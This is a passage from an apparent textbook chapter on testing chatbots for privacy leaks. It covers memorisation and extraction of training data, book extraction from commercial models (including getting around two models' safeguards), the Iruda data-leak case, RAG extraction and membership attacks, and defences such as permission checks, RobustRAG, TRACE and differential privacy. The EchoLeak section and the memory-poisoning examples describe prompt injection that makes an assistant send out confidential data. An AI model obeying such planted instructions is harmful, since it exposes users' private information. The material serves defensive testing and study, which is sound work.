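A lower debiased score suggests that a text comes from the training data. Suppose the name of a popular restaurant has a log-probability of −2 after the opening and −2.5 alone, for a score of 0.8. A complete travel plan has −4 after the opening and −16 alone, for a score of 0.25. Ranking by log-probability after the opening would put the restaurant name first, but the debiased score puts the travel plan first because the opening raises its probability much more.

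In the second test, the attacker already knew part of a state, so the researchers cut real training states short and had the bot complete them. They also introduced *schema-guided sampling*, which kept the bot from producing garbled states. They had ChatGPT pose as a customer and ask questions to find out which kinds of details the bot handled. The sampling program then allowed only the names of those details as field names, but left the values unrestricted.

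Given partial states, the attack recovered thousands of training states. Ranking by the debiased score gave a best precision of 100% for values and over 70% for full states. Ranking full states by plain perplexity did worse than random ranking here, because the genuine opening lowered the perplexity of even wrong completions.

Precision fell as the known opening of the state grew from one detail to about six, and then began to rise. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. If a user asks for a cheap restaurant at the start of a ten-turn conversation, that detail appears in the training data ten times, because each turn has its own state, while a detail from the last turn appears once. Many users also begin with the same request and then make different choices, so a longer opening can still have several reasonable continuations. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on each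 conversation as a whole to avoid this repetition, but don't test it.

The results depend on generous assumptions about the attacker. The attack needs word probabilities, which many chatbots hide. The attacker must also be able to start the model's output at the state marker, but an operator can keep users' text out of that part of the input. The partial states used in the attack came from the training data. Zhang and colleagues point out that real attackers might get fragments from debugging logs or already know part of someone's travel plans. They didn't test guessed openings, so the 100% and 70% figures don't apply to an attacker without such a fragment.

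The definition of success is also broad, because a state counts as correct if it matches any part of a training state. "Train, Friday, two people" counts, even though anyone could guess that combination, and a value such as a well-known restaurant's name may appear in many conversations. The precision figures include no comparison with bookings from conversations the model had never seen, so readers can't tell from them how many matches came from memorisation.

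One of the more specific combinations recovered described an expensive meal and a train for two from Cambridge to London King's Cross. Each detail is harmless alone, but together they could reveal someone's plans for the evening. A tester who searches only for names and phone numbers would miss such a combination.

### Books in large chat models

Researchers usually can't add canaries to the training data of a commercial chat model, so many of them test it with famous books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this in August and September 2025 with four models that were then on the market. The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* they recovered in one run with each:

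| Model | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

Gemini and Grok continued the book when asked, but the researchers had to get around the safeguards of the other two models. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, so the matches are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The settings differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised, and reported the best run for each. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

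These percentages can't be applied to private conversations, because the training data may contain many copies and quotations of a famous book but probably only one copy of a guest's chat with a hotel. The results do show that memorised text can still be extracted from a commercial chatbot despite its safeguards.

Counting only exact copies can miss much of what a model has memorised. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. An early Llama model had a 0.14 probability of continuing a passage exactly, and probabilities of 0.15 and 0.07 of producing two slightly altered versions. The chance of an exact or nearly exact copy was therefore at least 0.36. Greedy decoding produced one of the altered versions, so a test for exact copies would have recorded a failure.

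The same study tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. The share of passages that could be extracted from the model rose from 1.42% to 2.57% when near-exact copies were also counted. Whether to count these copies depends on the kind of secret, since a slightly altered sentence about a guest's illness reveals as much as the original, while a phone number with one wrong digit is useless to a stranger.

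### When a reproduced text proves memorisation

A model can also write a sentence from its training data without having memorised it, simply because the sentence is predictable. In 2026, researchers disagreed sharply about how to account for this.

Cooper (2026), who co-wrote the study of books in commercial models, criticised the paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. According to Cooper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. It gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt and generated 100 versions. It then counted every run of five or more words that matched the book, pooling the matches from all the versions.

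Cooper objects that five words are too few. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also supplied names, events and phrases, so a model could assemble a short match from the prompt. The paper removed runs of five words that appeared in the prompt, but this doesn't catch words the model rearranged. The paper also didn't run the same test on books published after the models' training.

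One of the paper's comparisons supports the objection. After fine-tuning on artificial stories, GPT-4o scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*, but no single output matched more than 18 words in a row. At least some of the higher scores may therefore come from short coincidental matches. Cooper accepts that the paper also found genuine copying, including passages of hundreds of words.

Other researchers have argued almost the opposite, that reproduced text is poor evidence of memorisation because models can also complete text they never saw. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) answered both sides in July by proposing that testers run the same procedure on training text and on similar text the model can't have seen. They count a result as memorisation only if it stands out from the results on the unseen text.

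They tried this with OLMo 2 32B and 10,000 Wikipedia passages, half from before its training ended and half from after. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly:

| Length of the continuation | Training passages reproduced | Rate expected from predictability alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For short continuations, about 24% of the apparent extractions could be false positives (1.84 divided by 7.54). For long ones, the share was about 5%, which is probably too high because the only match among the supposedly unseen passages was text the model had seen elsewhere.

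The comparison also shows that some tests for memorisation are flawed. These tests search for a short prompt that makes a model write a chosen sentence, and treat success as proof that the model memorised it. The researchers found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they also found one for a sentence that the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

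To test a single text, they calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen texts that score at least as high) / (1 + number of unseen texts)

If four of 999 unseen texts score at least as high as the text being tested, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A tester who treats any text with a p of up to 1% as memorised will wrongly accept about one unseen text in a hundred. The test works only if the tested and unseen texts are alike in length, subject and style. A text that fails the test may still be memorised, because another prompt could make the model repeat it.

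A text can also pass the test without being a practical risk. If the chance of producing it in one attempt is *P*, the chance of producing it at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author, which Llama 3.1 70B couldn't have been trained on. By this comparison, the model had memorised 68.5% of the older book. But only 12.3% would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 attempts, or 18.7% if near-exact copies count. Some of the rest would take far longer than the age of the universe to appear. For another novel, *Killer Instinct*, they found almost no evidence of memorisation.

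The distinction may also matter in court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe a German ruling that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics and a British ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion didn't contain copies of its training images. They expect US copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy only if the work is easy to extract.

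### Measuring it on the hotel assistant

The hotel's developers control the fine-tuning data, so they can run tests that outsiders can't run on a commercial chat model:

1. **Hold back conversations.** Before training, choose some guests at random and keep all their conversations out. Random choice is better than holding back the latest month, when guests may ask about different things. If one guest's chats end up on both sides, the comparison fails.
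2. **Add canaries to a private copy of the training data.** Invent guests with six-digit door codes. Put some codes in the guest's message as well as the reply and others only in the reply. Vary how often and how late they appear, and repeat the test with rare canaries only.
3. **Measure exposure.** Include some invented codes that never entered the training data, as a check. The testers don't need to score all million codes. If 10 out of 10,000 random codes beat the true one, its rank is about 1,000 and its exposure about 10.
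4. **Score real details.** Measure how probable the model finds each phone number in the receptionists' replies, and do the same for the guests held back. Remove the number from the earlier messages in both groups, or the test will measure copying.
5. **Generate replies** under the assistant's normal settings and count how often real details appear.

Suppose the testers score 2,000 phone numbers from the training data and set the threshold so that 1% of the held-back numbers pass. About 20 of the 2,000 would pass even if the model had memorised none of them. If 90 pass, that is about 70 more than expected by chance, so the model has probably memorised at least 3.5% of the numbers. The testers can't tell from this test which of the 90 passed by chance.

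The practical risk depends on the attacker. In the earlier example of a phone number with a probability of 0.001 per reply, a visitor needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the probability is one in a billion, the visitor needs about three billion attempts, which a limit on messages would easily prevent. The visitor must also work out which number is real if the model produces many invented ones. Exposure is the better measure for an attacker who has stolen the model's weights and can score every possible number.

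## Checking whether stored text exposes private information

A generator can reveal a guest's phone number only if the model memorised it during training, and even then extracting it may take thousands of attempts. A selector copies its replies word for word from the candidate repository, so a phone number in a single stored reply appears every time the selector chooses that reply. Canaries and exposure scores can't detect this because they measure what a model has memorised, and the number is stored in a file.

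If each question to the hotel assistant returned one of its 5,000 entries at random, a patient user could copy about 86% of them with 10,000 questions:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.86

Real questions bring up the popular replies repeatedly, so the true share would be lower, although an attacker can steer towards subjects that haven't come up yet. This matters a great deal if the entries are other people's private messages, but not if staff have approved every entry for the public to read, which is roughly how Google's Smart Reply feature for email worked.

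### Iruda's 100 million borrowed sentences

Iruda, also written Lee Luda, was a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The startup Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020, and it attracted more than 750,000 users in about three weeks.

Iruda's replies came from two older Scatter Lab apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users of Science of Love paid to have their chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app, analysed for signs of affection. Scatter Lab collected about 10 billion messages this way and chose 100 million of them for Iruda's repository, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. Each chat also involved a second person, and Kim points out in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the company never asked for that person's consent.

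In January 2021, users began to report private details in Iruda's replies. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* mentions real names and bank account numbers with the account holders' names. Bu's *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* adds detailed addresses. Some users also told Iruda the pet name an ex-partner had used for them and thought the reply sounded like the ex.

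Some of these reports are stronger evidence than others. Messages in a repository full of young couples' conversations will resemble those of many people's exes, so the similar tone proves little. A first name could belong to thousands of people, but an account number with the right holder's name is much harder to explain as a coincidence. According to Choi, users had held about 70 million conversations by early January, but none of the news stories says how many exposed private information, so the leak rate is unknown.

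Scatter Lab took Iruda offline on 11 January, mainly because of its abusive remarks about minorities and disabled people.

### Why cutting chats into sentences didn't make them safe

The company first said it had removed names, phone numbers, addresses and all other numbers from the data. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) reports that two days after the shutdown, the company conceded that its filters had missed some names depending on the context. On 15 January it still maintained that the repository held nothing that could identify a person. It gave two reasons, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*: the repository consisted of separate, independent sentences, and the model stored data only as vectors (lists of numbers).

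Splitting a conversation into separate sentences removes only some of the information that could identify someone. "I told the doctor yesterday" identifies nobody on its own, but "Send it to Minji's account at the bank by the station" still contains a name and a location. A persistent user can also ask follow-up questions and may get several sentences that the same person wrote.

Even a good filter is inadequate for a repository of 100 million sentences. If one sentence in a hundred, or one million in total, originally contained a name and the filter caught 99% of them, 10,000 would remain. At 20 seconds a sentence, one person would need more than 60 years without a break to read the whole repository and find them.

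Models can memorise training text, and embeddings can also reveal the text they represent. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, reconstructed 92% of 32-token texts exactly from their embeddings. An operator should therefore protect stored embeddings as carefully as the sentences themselves.

### What the regulator found

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced its findings on 28 April 2021. They concern three different collections of text, which press coverage often ran together:

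| Where the text was | What it contained | How an outsider could get it | What PIPC objected to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | About 100 million messages from women in their twenties | By chatting, since Iruda sent one stored sentence at a time | Sharing the messages without pseudonymising them |
| Training data for the model | About 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people | Only if the model had memorised text and could write it out | Use beyond the original purpose, with names, numbers and addresses left in |
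| Files on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 1,431 messages | By downloading them | Giving identifying details to anyone who looked |

PIPC described Iruda as selecting its replies from the repository. If Iruda produced all its replies this way, any private details in them came from the repository, and the 9.4 billion training messages only influenced which sentence it chose. Retraining the model on cleaner data would then not have stopped the leak.

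According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, mobile numbers and addresses before training, a finding that contradicts the company's account. The objection to the repository appears in *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석* (Park, 2021), a lawyer's commentary on the case. The company may well have run a name filter on the repository, but a filter that misses names can fall short of the legal meaning of pseudonymising.

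Scatter Lab put the files on GitHub with some of its AI models in October 2019, 14 months before Iruda's launch, and left them there until January 2021. They contained 22 first names and 34 place names, along with people's gender and their relationship to the person they were writing to. Park and Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, describe the places as districts and neighbourhoods, but the Future of Privacy Forum writes that the files left those out. Testing the chatbot could not have found this leak because the files were separate from Iruda's replies, so testers also need to ask where else the developers have put samples of the data.

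Scatter Lab had relied on a clause about "new service development" in the apps' terms and treated logging in as consent. PIPC ruled that users could not have expected Iruda from that wording. Park gives a reason specific to the repository, which is that users had not agreed to a service that might show their conversations to other people.

PIPC found eight violations. Some had little to do with chatbots, such as keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also collected data from about 200,000 children under 14 without their parents' consent. The total penalty was 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or about 15 US cents for each person whose messages the company used. Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) divides the penalty into a surcharge of 55.5 million won and a fine of 47.8 million. A month later, PIPC released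 *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), a self-checklist for AI developers and operators.

### The lawsuit

By 21 January 2021, 286 people had signed up to sue. Scatter Lab had promised to destroy the repository and the model once the official investigations ended, but the claimants asked the court to preserve the repository and the original messages as evidence. Without them, it might have been impossible to prove whose sentences Iruda had been using. An operator that discovers a leak should take the entries out of service at once, but it may need to keep a sealed copy as evidence that the chatbot can't search.

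Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* summarises the Seoul Eastern District Court's ruling for the claimants on 12 June 2025. The court rejected Scatter Lab's argument that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently. It also rejected the argument that training Iruda was scientific research, which would have made consent unnecessary.

Lee (2025) reports in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* that the awards range from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person. At the top rate, 259 awards would total more than the 2021 penalty. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as under appeal, so the ruling on the company's liability may change.

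### Getting stored documents out through the generator

A RAG system doesn't normally send its documents to the user, so private text leaks only if the search finds the passage and the generator repeats it or reveals what it contains. Both were easy to achieve in early tests.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, built RAG systems on two collections of sensitive text, one of company emails and one of conversations between patients and doctors. Each query combined text that steered the search towards a subject with an instruction to the generator to repeat the retrieved text. In some tests, around half of the queries exposed stored text.

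They also found that adding a store made the generator repeat less of its own training data. Moving private documents from the training data to a store can therefore reduce leaks from the training data but create leaks from the store. An operator who does this for privacy needs to test both the store and the model.

In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried similar requests on a range of open models and found that larger ones leaked more. Larger models are better at following instructions, including instructions to reveal stored text. They then attacked 25 randomly chosen custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people can build by uploading their own documents, and extracted stored text from all 25 within two queries. With a sample this small, the result is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 86%, which would still put confidential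 files at high risk.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much text 100 queries could recover from two stores:

| Store | Share recovered | Approximate number of words |
|---|---|---|
| A book of 77,000 words | 41% | 32,000 |
| A collection of 1,569,000 words | 3% | 47,000 |

The attack took more text from the larger store, but a much smaller share of its contents. For private records, the amount of text taken and the number of people in it usually matter more than the share.

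These results describe systems of 2023 and 2024, and a current chatbot may refuse a blunt request to repeat its documents. But refusing that request doesn't protect the information in them. *Silent Leaks* (2025) describes an attack made up entirely of ordinary-looking questions:

1. The attacker starts with a list of keywords on the store's general subject, such as illnesses for a medical assistant.
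2. A program turns a keyword into a natural question and sends it.
3. If the answer contains useful information, the program moves on to closely related keywords. If it doesn't, the program avoids that area.
4. The attacker collects the answers until they cover much of what the store contains.

The paper reports that, with defences on, its attack outperformed earlier ones by more than 80% in extraction efficiency and 90% in success rate. Those defences checked for suspicious requests or copied text, and this attack needs neither. A substitute system built from the collected answers also performed comparably to the original, so an attacker doesn't need the original wording to build a rival.

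The harm from exposing stored text depends on what the text contains. A hotel wants guests to know its pool hours, so a visitor who asks 500 questions about the pool does no harm. But if a manager has uploaded a file of guest complaints, the assistant could paraphrase a particular complaint, and a test that counts only exact copies would miss it.

### Finding out whether a document is in the store

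The presence of a document in the store can itself be private. If a clinic's chatbot searches letters from patients with one disease, an outsider who learns that a particular patient's letter is in the store also learns that patient's diagnosis.

Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2025) designed the membership attack in *Riddle Me This!* for this situation. The attacker, who already has the document, uses a language model to write questions that are hard to answer without it, then puts them to the chatbot one at a time and counts the correct answers. Thirty questions per document were enough and cost less than two US cents. When the researchers allowed 1% of absent documents to be mistaken for stored ones, the attack identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier methods. Simple detectors flagged earlier attacks' queries up to 76 times as often as this attack's.

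Thirty questions can be enough to tell whether a document is in the store, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the chatbot can only guess when the document is missing. It would then get about 15 right, with only a 0.8% chance of getting 22 or more. With the document in the store, it might get 27 right, so a threshold of 22 separates the two cases well.

In practice, the chatbot may answer questions correctly about a document that isn't stored, because the answers were in its training data or are in a similar document. A hotel's standard apology letter is an extreme case, because a hundred guests may have received nearly the same text. Testers should therefore try the attack on absent documents that closely resemble the stored ones, and use those results to set the threshold.

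An attacker who checks many documents will also collect false alarms. If only five of 1,000 candidates are in the store, a 1% error rate produces about ten false alarms and at most five correct results. The attack is more worrying when someone wants to check one particular document. Like Song and Shmatikov's test, it can also help people who suspect a company of using their messages.

### EchoLeak

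In all of these attacks, the attacker questions the chatbot directly. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw it named EchoLeak, which didn't require this. The flaw affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files.

The attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, the search could pick up the email along with internal documents. Instructions hidden in the email could then make Copilot put information from those documents into a web address. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without anyone clicking a link.

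Microsoft confirmed the flaw, rated it critical and fixed it on its own servers. The company found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers. EchoLeak therefore shows that such a leak was possible in a widely used product, but not how often such leaks happen.

The leak was possible because the software put an outsider's text and confidential text in the same input and left a way for data to leave the company. Checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped it, because the employee was entitled to read every document involved. A tester who reads only the replies could miss such a leak, so the test also has to record every web address, image and outside service that a reply causes the software to load or contact.

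### Tracing marked records through the hotel's stores

The hotel assistant's two stores need different tests. Every visitor may see any of the 5,000 approved replies, so the test is whether any of them contains private information. The profiles are supposed to contain private details, so the test is whether those details reach the wrong person.

A program can search the stored entries for phone numbers, email addresses, booking references and account numbers, and a second program can look for names. The testers should first exclude details the hotel wants to publish, such as its own phone number. The search should also cover translations, backups and any samples that developers have shared outside the company.

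The testers can estimate how much the scan misses by adding 200 invented details to a private copy of the repository, phrased in the various ways that guests and staff write such details. If the scan finds 180 of them, it catches about 90%. If it also finds 45 real details, the repository probably contains about 50, so the scan missed about five. This estimate holds only if the invented details are as hard to spot as the real ones.

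If there are 5,000 entries, staff can read them all in about 28 hours, at 20 seconds each. They should also look for combinations of details that identify someone, such as "The couple who got married here in May and complained about the flood".

For a larger store, the testers can read a random sample. If they find nothing private in 300 entries, about 1% of the whole store could still contain private information. That would be 50 entries in the hotel's repository and a million in one the size of Iruda's.

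The testers plant records of invented guests in a private copy of the system. Each record contains a booking reference that appears nowhere else and an unusual fact, such as an allergy to lychees. The reference makes word-for-word leaks easy to count. The unusual fact reveals leaks in which the generator rewords the record, but a person has to read those replies.

The hotel should write down who may see what information before the test. Otherwise, staff may be tempted to call each surprising result acceptable after seeing it.

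The testers should ask the same questions as a visitor who hasn't logged in, as two different guests, and as members of staff. The questions should include ordinary requests, direct requests for the stored text, and a long series of harmless-looking questions about the same subject. The testers should also send an email from an invented guest, which reception copies into a profile, to see whether an outsider's text affects what happens to other records.

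**Count at each stage.** As in the tests with planted entries, the testers record whether the marked record reached the generator and the reply. They also record whether any of it left the system by another route. Suppose they get these invented results, with nothing leaving by another route:

| Who asks | Whose record | Allowed? | Questions | Record reached the generator | Marked detail in the reply |
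|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor, not logged in | Any guest's | No | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Guest A | Guest A's | Yes | 100 | 88 | 71 |
| Guest A | Guest B's | No | 400 | 12 | 1 |
| Receptionist | A guest's at another hotel in the chain | No | 200 | 150 | 97 |

Guest A saw one of Guest B's details once in 400 questions, a rate of 0.25%. But the software loaded the wrong profile 12 times, or 3%. In the other 11 cases, the details stayed private only because the generator's replies left them out. A different question or a new version of the model could have revealed them, so the developers should treat all 12 as failures.

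The receptionist's results suggest a different fault. The software probably has no rule separating one hotel's guests from another's, so every receptionist in the chain can read every profile. Guests would never notice this in their own chats.

The visitor's result of zero is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%, and the testers can narrow that range by asking more questions.

The second row also belongs in the test, even though it involves no leak. If Guest A could not retrieve their own record, the zeros elsewhere might only mean that the search was broken.

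Finally, the testers should close one invented guest's account and ask the questions again, because a deleted profile, like a deleted planted entry, may remain in the search index.

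## Choosing defences and deciding when testing is enough

Each part of a chatbot needs its own defence. A toxicity filter won't detect a false account number, and a permission check won't stop a generator from repeating a phone number it memorised. Defences also have drawbacks, such as slower replies, extra work for staff or lost answers, and developers should measure these along with the benefit. A chatbot that refused every question would pass most security tests, so *PRA-RAG* (2026) defines its goal as the lowest attack success that keeps accuracy above a level the operator has chosen.

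### Limiting a chatbot to common replies

Google's Smart Reply suggested three short answers to an incoming email, and the user could send one with a tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that helped with 10% of the replies people sent from Google's Inbox email app on mobile.

Its seq2seq model could have written replies freely, but its most probable reply might be rude ("Leave me alone") or too familiar ("thanks hon!"). Banning certain words would not have solved this, because people can be offensive in ordinary words. Google therefore limited the system to a fixed set of replies, which it built in four steps:

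1. A program replaced rare words, personal names, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders.
2. It kept only the most frequent sentences, a few million in all.
3. It grouped these by meaning, starting from about 100 groups with a few hand-picked examples each.
4. People checked whether the leading sentences in each group belonged there.

When an email arrived, the model searched for the stored reply with the highest probability. Scoring all the millions of replies would have taken too long, so the designers arranged them in a tree that branches at each word. A beam search then followed only branches that led to a stored reply. With a beam of 16, it found the same top reply as a full search in 93% of cases.

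The system gave up a lot of variety. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so a set of common sentences could never include them. Smart Reply made suggestions for only about 11% of emails, and a separate model blocked suggestions when a short answer seemed unsuitable. A hotel assistant limited in this way would have to pass many questions to staff.

In return, no message could make Smart Reply suggest a sentence outside the set. The set was also unlikely to include a private remark that only one person had written, whereas Iruda's repository held 100 million sentences from private chats. However, the rule for admitting sentences should count how many people wrote a sentence, rather than how often it occurs. Otherwise, if one receptionist ends every message with a private phone number, that number would count as a common sentence.

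The human check covered meaning, not privacy or safety. The model could also choose the wrong reply, and it favoured positive replies so strongly that the designers had to force a negative option into the list. A hotel assistant with the same tendency might agree to a late checkout that the hotel can't offer. Smart Reply's users could ignore a bad suggestion, but a chatbot sends its choice immediately. Google kept the fixed set in the next version, described in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017).

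### Checking permissions and recording where text came from

When a chatbot draws on private records, the software should check the user's permissions before passing any records to the generator. An instruction such as "don't reveal other guests' details" is a much weaker defence, because the generator has already received the details and may reveal them anyway.

It also matters whether the software filters out forbidden notes before or after it searches. If the five best matches for a guest's question are all notes about other guests, filtering after the search leaves the generator with nothing. Searching only permitted notes gives it the guest's own notes instead. Where a search follows links from one record to another, the software has to check permissions at every step, as a system called Retrieval Pivot does, according to Xu and colleagues.

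Permission checks take little time, but they depend on correct rules and logins. They also can't stop an attack like EchoLeak, which misuses a legitimate user's access.

Provenance records help with planted text as well as with training conversations. For each entry, the operator stores who wrote it, who changed it and when, and who approved it. Some systems also sign these records cryptographically so nobody can alter them unnoticed. But a signature doesn't make an entry true. The hotel's translator is a legitimate editor, so the false bank details would have a valid record. So a second person should approve every change to a payment reply, including its translations.

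A chatbot that saves its own memories can use the source of a message to decide whether to keep it. Torres and colleagues propose a defence called AM-Sentry, which has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a language model scores each possible memory from 0 to 1 on four points, and a program combines the scores:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

risk = type × (1 − origin)

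The program saves a memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its risk is below 0.6. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. If it contains an instruction, which has a type score of 1.0, the risk is 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program rejects it. But a colleague's supposed new email address counts as contact information, which has a type score of only 0.1, so its risk is 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, its usefulness is at least 0.6, and the program saves it. In one of the researchers' examples, the attacker planted a false address.

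The middle level still let through at least 70% of politely worded planted messages with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that checks the first model's scores for signs of manipulation. It let through an average of 15% with three of the four language models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B.

AM-Sentry can screen memories again when the agent retrieves them. With this screen and the strictest level, the attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with the three stronger models, and 20% of the time with Llama. In the memory system whose results the researchers discuss in detail, scores for correct answers mostly fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. The extra model calls also take time and money.

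### Answering from isolated passages

Some defences assume that planted text will reach the generator and try to limit its effect. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, do this with a method called RobustRAG. One version works as follows:

1. The generator answers the question separately from each of ten retrieved passages.
2. A program extracts the keywords from the ten answers and counts how many answers contain each one.
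3. It drops keywords that appear in too few answers.
4. The generator writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

For short factual questions, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the answers, or in three if that is fewer, to be kept. Answers of "I don't know" don't count. With ten answers, the threshold is two. A single planted passage affects only one answer, so a false account number that appears nowhere else is dropped. If only five passages produce an answer, the threshold falls to one and the false number is kept.

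A planted passage can change each keyword's count by at most one, so a program can check every set of keywords that could result. It runs the generator on each set and records the worst answer. If that answer is correct, this proves that no single planted passage, whatever its wording, can make the answer wrong.

On 100 questions about recent news, Mistral-7B, a small 2023 model, answered 71% correctly with RobustRAG and 69% with ordinary RAG when there was no attack. The proof guarantees that RobustRAG will answer 38% correctly even under the attacks it covers, while ordinary RAG has no guarantee. The other 33 questions that RobustRAG answered correctly may or may not be vulnerable. In tests with two known attacks, RobustRAG cut the attacks' success rate from over 90% in the worst cases to 15% or less. Unlike the 38% guarantee, this result applies only to those two attacks, and Xiang and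 colleagues warn that stronger attacks have overturned many such results.

This version needs up to 11 runs of the generator per question instead of one. The guarantee also holds only for a fixed number of planted passages. That number was one in the main tests, whereas PoisonedRAG usually planted five. Useful genuine passages must also outnumber planted ones. The hotel's store may have only one entry with the correct account number, so one false entry would leave the method without a majority.

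Two newer defences rely on opposite signs of planted text. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that differ from the majority, and its guarantee holds only if most passages are genuine. *GuardRAG* (2026) removes suspicious groups of similar passages. It works less well when the search returns only a few planted passages, and it may discard genuine ones that agree with each other. The better choice therefore depends on how many entries an attacker could add.

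*PRA-RAG* offers another kind of guarantee, an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of what the system retrieves. This may not help with bank details, because changing one digit hardly alters the meaning of a sentence.

### Tracing an answer to planted text

TRACE, a detector by Chen and colleagues, looks for the words that push a generator towards an attacker's answer. It uses the model's gradients to find the five most influential words or word-pieces in each retrieved text, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same phrase is influential in several texts, TRACE runs a second check with that phrase as the expected answer. It raises an alarm if influential words again recur across the texts.

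The alarm often also reveals the answer the attacker intended. If that answer is an account number, the hotel can search its store for every entry containing it and use the provenance records to see who added them.

TRACE detected 95% to 100% of attacks on three small models at its most sensitive setting, with five planted texts per question. It took about one second per question on two of the models and nine seconds on the third. A balanced setting detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean questions. The lowest reported false-alarm rate, about 8%, came from a third setting.

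Even a modest false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose the hotel assistant used TRACE for 10,000 questions a month and the search returned planted texts for ten of them. The balanced setting would catch about nine of the ten but also raise about 1,300 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE for initial screening, with a further check before anyone acts on an alarm.

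TRACE also raises more false alarms when clean passages agree with each other. Its false-alarm rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three clean passages supported the right answer. Because TRACE depends on repetition, it isn't designed to catch a single planted text, and several newer attacks can succeed with only one.

### Reducing what a generator memorises

*Deduplication* removes repeated text from the training data, because models tend to memorise text they see often. Chat data needs special care because, as Zhang and colleagues describe, one booking detail can appear in the training examples for many turns. A program that looks for identical examples would miss this repetition, since the examples differ. Developers should instead count how often each phone number or booking detail appears and limit the repeats.

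Deduplication takes little effort, but it doesn't protect a secret that appears only once. In the first experiment by Carlini and colleagues, a model memorised a social security number from one sentence added to its training data.

Removing identifiers from the training data protects such secrets directly. The hotel can replace each phone number with a placeholder before training, so the generator never learns the number, and have ordinary software insert the correct one into a reply when needed. But filters miss some identifiers, as Iruda's did, so developers should run the memorisation tests even after cleaning the data.

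*Differential privacy*, the only defence that stopped memorisation in Carlini and colleagues' tests, limits the influence of each record. During training, the software caps the size of the adjustment that each record can cause and adds random noise to the combined adjustment. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε). If D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ by one record, then for any possible group of outcomes S:

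P(outcome in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome in S | D′) + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for cases in which the main limit fails. A smaller ε gives more privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain record was in the training data. Ignoring δ, the model can raise that belief only to the following levels:

| ε | e^ε | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
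| 1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

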